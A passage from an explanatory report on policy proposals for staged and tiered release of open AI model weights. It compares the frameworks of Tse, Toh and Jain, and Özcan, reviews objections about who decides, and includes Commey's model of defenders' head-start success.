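- **Yellow:** the developer restricts access or widens it in stages, for example by admitting vetted researchers first.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

To place a model, the developer tests what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it by tampering with the weights, compares the model with tools people already have, and checks whether its safeguards survive further training. Tse and colleagues want developers to set a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones. They also want the most intensive testing, including outside audits, for any open model that is more capable than the best closed models.

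The zones depend on society's defences as well as the model. If more DNA manufacturers screened their orders, a model could move from red to yellow without any change to its weights. Waiting therefore has a benefit that the worked example leaves out, since defences can improve even while the evidence about a model stays the same. If new evidence puts a published model in the red zone, the developer can't withdraw it, and society has to rely on other defences.

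In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose regulating who gets access to AI models instead of leaving developers to choose how to release them. Models for learning would have deliberately limited abilities and could be fully open. More capable models for research and business would come with identity checks and monitoring that tighten as the models become more capable. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and the weights would not be available for public download.

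A model's tier depends on its capability, how independently it acts, the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The most worrying of these decides the tier, so a model built for education would still go into the top tier if it had dangerous biological abilities. If a developer hasn't shown that a model is safe, or if others can remove its safeguards, the model may have to stay one tier higher until there is better evidence.

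The table also includes the 2025 proposal by Özcan and colleagues. They suggest letting only credentialed researchers download models above a safety threshold, an approach modelled on how medical databases control access to patient data.

| Proposal | Evidence needed for wider access | Who decides | Could the most capable weights become public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Safety tests and the readiness of defences, with no set standard yet | The developer | Yes, as the last stage |
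| Tse and colleagues | Tampering tests, comparison with existing tools, durable safeguards and society's resilience | Mainly the developer | Yes, if the risk becomes acceptable |
| Toh and Jain | Tests of dangerous abilities and proof of safety | Preferably an independent body | Not while they are in the top tier |
| Özcan and colleagues | Demonstrated safety, judged by shared standards | Developers, with standards from AI safety institutes and other experts | Perhaps never, for some models |

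### Objections to the proposals

The main dispute is over who decides when to restrict open weights. Toh and Jain argue that letting developers classify their own models is fast but lacks independent verification. They consider legal thresholds authoritative but slow and crude, and prefer evaluators such as national AI safety institutes. Zhang notes that government bodies have recognised restrictions on open weights as one of the strongest safeguards, yet have no clear procedure for deciding when to impose them.

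GLM-5.3 illustrates the weakness of leaving the decision to the developer. Axios reported that Z.AI set its two-week delay before it had finished testing the safeguards, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI published the weights after the two weeks. Z.AI could presumably have extended the delay after a bad result, but outsiders can't tell from a timetable fixed in advance how bad that result would have had to be.

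The tiers have a different problem, because Toh and Jain reserve the top one for models "at or near the frontier", and the frontier moves. If a model dropped a tier because newer ones had overtaken it, its weights could become public while it was still dangerous. If it stayed in the top tier because of its biological abilities, the restriction could last indefinitely, which option value alone doesn't justify. Credentialed downloads also reduce the control that makes waiting attractive, because one approved user can leak the weights, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

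Commey questions how much a head start for selected defenders achieves. It gives them an exclusive advantage only if they finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate of $\mu$ a year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of $\lambda$, and the head start lasts $\tau$ years, the probability of success is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right).$$

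If sophisticated attackers have Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95 and defenders need six months on average, a two-week head start succeeds 7 per cent of the time and a six-month one 52 per cent. For a biological defence that takes two years on average, even a year's head start succeeds only 26 per cent of the time. The calculation also assumes that none of the selected defenders leaks the model.

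Staging therefore suits cybersecurity better than biology, where an early stage may be most useful for running the missing laboratory trials. Neither Thinking Machines nor Tse and colleagues specify what trial result would justify publishing the weights.
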